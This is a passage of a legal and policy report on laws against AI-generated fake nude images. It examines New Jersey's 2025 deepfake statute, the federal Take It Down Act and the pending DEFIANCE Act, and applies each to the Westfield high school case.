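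In his veto message, *Assembly Committee Substitute for Assembly Bill No. 3540* (New Jersey Governor's Office, 2025), Murphy wrote that general criminal laws might not sufficiently punish or deter people who exploit deepfakes. But he noted that opponents had challenged similar laws in other states under the First Amendment, and he asked for more precise language. The bill had made it a third-degree crime to share a deepfake that the sharer "reasonably should know" was made illegally. Murphy reduced this to the fourth degree and required knowledge or recklessness. He also removed a clause that let a jury infer that a deepfake's maker had no right to create it if the maker had broken an AI system's terms of service.

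Murphy's changes probably make the law easier to defend in court, but one makes it weaker against fake nudes. The marked-up text of *P.L. 2025, Chapter 40* (New Jersey Legislature, 2025) shows that the earlier bill exempted implausible content only if it was also criticism, satire or something similar. Murphy's wording exempts anything that a reasonable viewer would not believe. A boy who captioned a fake nude "made with AI" could argue that he had broken no law, even though the girl might feel nearly as humiliated. An Assembly committee foresaw this in March 2024, and its version of the bill accepted clear labeling as a defense except for images that showed intimate parts or sexual acts. Another committee dropped that exception when it rewrote the bill in May.

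### Applying the law to Westfield

New Jersey cannot prosecute the Westfield boys under the law, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the act. The hypothetical that follows assumes that the law was in force in the summer of 2023 and that the boy did what Doe's first lawsuit alleges.

The pictures would probably meet the definition. According to Moen, the complaint describes the girls as "seemingly posing nude in a sexually explicit manner," and posing is conduct that never took place. The prosecutor would still have to show that the pictures looked real, which is difficult without copies. Using an app to make them counts as generating them, the girls had not agreed to it, and sending them to a Snapchat group counts as disclosure. The exceptions for satire and news would not apply.

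The main dispute would be over the boy's purpose. Harassment and cyber-harassment in New Jersey both require a purpose to harass, and he could say he wanted to amuse his friends and keep the girls from finding out. Child endangerment fits better, because the state's ban on sexual images of children does not require a purpose to upset them. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told Hadero in 2023 that New Jersey's existing law on the sexual exploitation of minors might already apply to Westfield. If she was right, the boy would also have broken the deepfake law, but prosecutors could have charged him without it. If she was wrong and prosecutors could not prove harassment or another offense, the deepfake law would not have covered him either. Friends who forwarded the pictures without a criminal purpose of their own would then also have gone free, because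 their offense depends on the maker's.

The statute has no special rules for minors, so a case against a 15- or 16-year-old would normally go through the juvenile system. A family court judge would decide, without a jury, whether the student was delinquent. The longest custodial term for a third-degree offense would be two years, compared with five for an adult, and a first offender would be more likely to get probation or counseling.

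Doe could have sued him under this law too. If a court counted making an image and each time he shared it as separate violations, the damages for one image shared ten times would be at least $11,000. That is a small fraction of what she is seeking under federal law. Witnesses could still have stayed silent by invoking the Fifth Amendment, because the same conduct would have been a state crime.

The law would not have solved the lack of evidence that police cited in January 2024. It gives them no new power to search a phone or compel a witness, and it requires proof of purpose, which would most likely have to come from messages on the boys' phones. Allowing people to show images to a school administrator might have helped slightly, by reassuring a student who had a copy and wanted to report it. Police can evidently get search warrants in such a case without a law on fabricated sexual images.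 In the Issaquah case, the police chief told Hadero that her officers had obtained several, and Washington State did not pass such a law until the following year.

No prosecution or civil claim under the New Jersey law had become widely known by late 2026. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because juvenile cases are generally confidential. Prosecutors in the better-known cases have used federal law, as they did against two men whose arrests were reported in *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (Offenhartz, 2026).

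### Florida and other states

Florida's law on altered sexual depictions was better suited to fake nudes at a school. Police used it to arrest the two middle school students in December 2023, on charges that were third-degree felonies, according to Forbes. Florida prosecutors did not have to connect the pictures to a second offense, while New Jersey prosecutors do. Still, a similar law might not have led to charges in Westfield, because the Florida police may have had better evidence.

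Several other states had acted before the Manis began to campaign. Virginia, Georgia and Hawaii already had criminal laws against deepfake pornography when Texas, Minnesota and New York passed theirs in 2023, according to Hadero. California and Illinois let victims sue but had not made deepfake pornography a crime. By the end of 2024, more than a dozen states had enacted laws against digitally created or altered CSAM, and by April 2025 at least 20 states had laws on election deepfakes, according to WHYY's *Creating and sharing deceptive AI-generated media is now a crime*. By 2026 most states had some law against sexual deepfakes, but these laws differ in whether they cover adults, whether making an image is enough to break them and whether the victim can sue.

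New Jersey's deepfake law is the only state law with a documented connection to the Manis. They cannot have influenced the laws that came before November 2023. Their many interviews may have encouraged legislators elsewhere after that, but the effect of those interviews is hard to separate from that of other cases, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift that millions of people saw in January 2024.

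Franks thought the best remedy was a federal law, which would protect people equally in every state and could penalize the companies that profit from the apps. The Manis were already planning a trip to Washington, D.C., in December 2023, while Corrado's bill was still pending in Trenton.

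## The federal Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes. It also requires many websites and apps to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Manis had been campaigning in Washington for 16 months when Trump signed the act, but they had started with a different bill. A case in Texas prompted the Take It Down Act.

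### The Manis' federal campaign

On January 16, 2024, the Manis held a press conference in Washington with Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman from New York, and Tom Kean Jr., the Republican who represents Westfield, his hometown. Morelle had introduced his Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act in 2022 and again in May 2023, before the girls learned of the images. The bill would have made sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime and let victims sue anonymously, according to NBC New York's *Victim of deepfake porn at NJ high school pushes for federal law*. *Congressman Joe Morelle Takes Action to End AI Generated Deepfake Pornography* (Office of Congressman Joe Morelle, 2024) described the Manis as working to pass it. Kean became the bill's first Republican co-sponsor after he heard about the case. He had also introduced his own bill to require labels on AI-generated content,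 according to Fox's *Kean makes push for regulations on AI misuse* (2024).

More than 50 members of the House supported Morelle's bill by March 2024, but it did not become law. When Dorota Mani testified to the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that month, Morelle asked her what Congress could do. She proposed bringing together the companies that host such images and the payment companies that help them spread, without waiting for legislation. Another witness, Carl Szabo of the technology trade group NetChoice, said the law on CSAM required "an actual photo." He was wrong about altered pictures of identifiable children, which federal law already covered, but the belief that it didn't cover them probably helped the case for new bills.

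The Texas case also came to light in October 2023. A student in Aledo, near Fort Worth, altered innocent photos of several classmates, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry, to make the girls look nude, and posted the results on Snapchat from an anonymous account. The pictures stayed up for months. Snapchat removed them within an hour after Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted the company. Cruz said it should not take a senator's phone call to get such pictures removed. In June 2024 he introduced the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota.

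In September 2024 Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from the Manis' home state of New Jersey, blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote. He then negotiated changes to which websites it covered and became a co-sponsor. In November, Dorota Mani told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that Cruz's bill "deeply resonates" with her and her daughter because it would let victims get images taken down. The Senate passed it in December. House leaders put the bill into a large spending package but dropped it when the package ran into trouble, and Cruz had to reintroduce it in January 2025.

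The Senate passed the new bill on February 13, 2025. On March 3, First Lady Melania Trump held a roundtable at the Capitol to promote it, and Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry took part. The House passed the bill on April 28 by 409 votes to 2.

The Manis had a modest influence on the Act. The clearest effect of their case on Congress was Kean's support for Morelle's bill, which failed. The provision that forces websites to act came from what happened to the girls in Aledo. The Senate had already passed the bill twice by the time Francesca appeared with Melania Trump, and only two House members opposed it, so its passage did not depend on any one family. The Manis contributed by making the problem look national, because two similar cases in one month, in a Republican state and a Democratic one, were harder to dismiss than one. Even *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025), which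 criticizes the Act, traces it to two high school students who became victims in October 2023 and to their families' calls for federal action.

### The new crimes

The Congressional Research Service divides the Act into new criminal prohibitions and new duties for online platforms. The criminal part covers anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls an intimate deepfake a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person looking at the whole picture could not distinguish it from a real one.

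If a deepfake shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or that the publication caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

If the person depicted is under 18, her consent is irrelevant, but prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The rule for minors is narrower than the rule for adults in one respect, because harm to the girl is not enough by itself.

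The Act also punishes threats to publish, if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Offense | Image of an adult | Image of a minor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a real image or a deepfake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a deepfake | 18 months | 30 months |

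A court that convicts someone of publishing such images must also order the offender to compensate the victim and to forfeit the images, any profits and the devices used. The Act exempts good-faith reports to the police, legal proceedings, medical purposes and attempts to help the person shown.

Another exception, which matters more for schools, is that the publishing offenses do not apply to images that already count as child pornography, which older statutes punish much more severely. For minors, the Act mostly covers images that those statutes do not reach. Its definition of an intimate image comes from 15 U.S.C. § 6851, the 2022 law on private lawsuits, and includes bare genitals and the bare breasts of a girl past puberty. The picture does not have to be "lascivious." The Act clearly covers a fake topless photo of a 15-year-old girl, which might fall outside the child pornography laws.

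### The 48-hour rule

The removal duty applies to covered platforms, which are websites, online services and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for user posts or regularly publish or host NCII as part of their business. The definition excludes internet providers, email, and sites such as online newspapers whose content is mostly their own.

Covered platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a way to report images. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement of good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. A parent or lawyer can send the request on a girl's behalf. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies.

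The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Act. It can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation and can act against nonprofit platforms as well as companies. The Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform that ignores them.

### Applying the Act to Westfield

Prosecutors cannot use the Act against the Westfield boys because it became law almost two years after the pictures were made. If it had been in force in the summer of 2023, it would have covered only some of the alleged conduct.

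Making a fake nude image is not a crime under the Act. A boy who created fake nudes of his classmates and kept them on his phone would not have violated it, although he might have broken child pornography laws. New Jersey's deepfake law does cover making such images, if the maker has a criminal purpose.

Sending the pictures to a Snapchat group is harder to classify, because the Act does not define "publish." A defense lawyer could argue that publishing means making something public, and that Congress would have chosen a broader word to cover private messages. Section 6851 uses "disclose," which expressly includes transferring an image. Prosecutors could answer that the Act's heading refers to "disclosure" and its forfeiture clause to material "distributed" in violation of the law. In defamation law, telling one other person counts as publication. The prosecutors' reading fits group sharing,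 where a picture reaches many classmates at once, better than it fits a message between two friends.

The boy's intent would be easier to prove under the Act than under New Jersey's harassment laws. Even if he said he only wanted to amuse his friends, a jury could infer from fake nudes being passed around a group of boys that he meant to degrade the girls or to arouse someone, and either intent is enough under the Act.

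The removal duty would have done little for the girls in October 2023. They had never seen the pictures and could not have told Snapchat where to find them, and self-deleting messages from the summer would already have disappeared. The duty is better suited to the Aledo case, where the pictures were on an account that anyone could point to. It applies regardless of when an image was made or posted, so if one of the 2023 Westfield pictures appeared on a public site, the girl shown in it could still demand its removal.

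The Act does little to restrict nudify apps. An app that delivers a picture to one customer has arguably not published it. The app might count as a covered platform if it regularly makes NCII available, but its operators would then only have to remove particular images on request, and a girl cannot request the removal of a picture she doesn't know about. The Act does not require such an app to close, which is what Doe seeks in her suit against ClothOff.

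Minnesota has tried to ban the technology itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block that law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad and thinks it probably violates the First Amendment.

The Act applies to "any person," so a 15-year-old could face charges, but this is unlikely because federal prosecutors leave most juvenile cases to the states and New Jersey now has its own deepfake offense. Dorota Mani told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that the Act would give schools a tool to respond to AI misconduct "instead of hiding behind lack of laws." The Act makes that excuse harder to use, but it places no duty on schools.

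### The censorship objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, opposed the bill mainly because of the removal duty. It argued that platforms would take down lawful material because they would have too little time to check complaints. Miers calls nonconsensual intimate imagery a serious harm but describes the Act as "a weapon of mass censorship."

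The Act's text supports much of this argument. A platform that leaves up a reported image risks a federal penalty, while one that removes it in good faith is protected from lawsuits over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Small companies especially have a strong incentive to delete reported images without investigating. The exception for matters of public concern appears in the criminal part of the Act but not in the removal part, so a politician could demand the removal of a newsworthy nude photo that nobody could be prosecuted for publishing. US copyright law has a similar takedown system, which people have often abused, but unlike the Take It Down Act, it gives the person who posted the material a way to contest a complaint.

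The Act exempts email but not direct messages, and a company cannot inspect messages encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The foundation and its allies fear that companies will weaken encryption to comply.

Supporters reply that delay causes the damage. In Aledo, the girls and their parents had no way to make Snapchat act, and a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon. Supporters can also point to limits in the law's text. A complaint must be signed and made in good faith, and the FTC can act only when a platform fails to "reasonably comply." The image must also show nudity or sexual conduct, so an insulting cartoon of a clothed president does not qualify.

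Ari Waldman, a law professor, told the House hearing in 2024 that the First Amendment does not protect sexual deepfakes that people could mistake for real, and that the supreme courts of Minnesota and Illinois had upheld laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery. That is a good defense of the Act's criminal provisions, but it does not answer the objection to the removal duty, which concerns lawful images. Congress could have met most of that objection, with little harm to victims, by letting people appeal a removal while the image stayed down.

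The FTC's role as enforcer adds to the concern. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, and early in his second term he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of NCII and supports the Act's aims, warned that platforms close to the administration might feel free to ignore complaints, while others might be overwhelmed by false ones.

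### Enforcement through 2026

The criminal provisions took effect immediately, and the first conviction came in April 2026. James Strahler, an Ohio man, had used AI to make sexual images of adults and children in his neighborhood. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a court sentenced him in September to 15 years in prison for crimes that also involved real images and threats of violence. The Act allows at most three years for each offense, so his other crimes probably account for much of the sentence. His case is therefore little guide to how courts would treat a teenager who shared pictures of classmates.

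In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The department called the images "digitally forged," which is close to the Act's term.

The FTC has moved more cautiously against platforms. Around the May deadline it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to a complaint site if a platform has not acted after 48 hours. By early December, no fine or lawsuit against a platform under the removal rule was widely known. Warnings may have been enough to make large companies comply, but there are no good public figures on how many requests platforms receive, how many they meet on time or how much lawful material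 they delete. This makes it hard to test the supporters' hopes or the critics' fears.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act does not let victims sue, as Morelle's bill would have. The DEFIANCE Act, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, has championed in the House, would allow such suits. In her 2024 Senate testimony, Dorota Mani named it among the important AI bills.

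According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the bill would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the person shown did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue from her 18th birthday or from when she discovered the image, whichever came later. Courts could let her use a pseudonym and order the defendant to delete the pictures.

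In a case like Westfield's, the bill would cover making an image, which the Take It Down Act does not, and would also cover a boy who asked a friend for one. Labeling the picture as fake would not be a defense, though it might be under New Jersey's law. The bill would also expand § 6851 to cover deepfakes explicitly, so future plaintiffs would not have to argue over whether a generated body is their own. It would probably not help Doe with the 2023 images, because courts generally presume that new liability does not apply to past conduct.

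Waldman told the House in 2024 that a right to sue has limits. Lawsuits are expensive and put the burden on the victim, and many defendants, including most 15-year-olds, have no money to pay damages. The bill also would not make witnesses talk, which has been Doe's main difficulty so far.

The bill has drawn support from some of the Take It Down Act's opponents, because it targets the people who make and share deepfakes and gives platforms no new reason to delete lawful speech. One of them, the digital rights group Fight for the Future, praises its specificity in Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

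The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but the House did not. The Senate passed the current version on January 13, 2026, but the House had still not voted on it when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to lobby for it. Fight for the Future warns that supporters will have to start over in the next Congress if the House does not vote before it adjourns in December.
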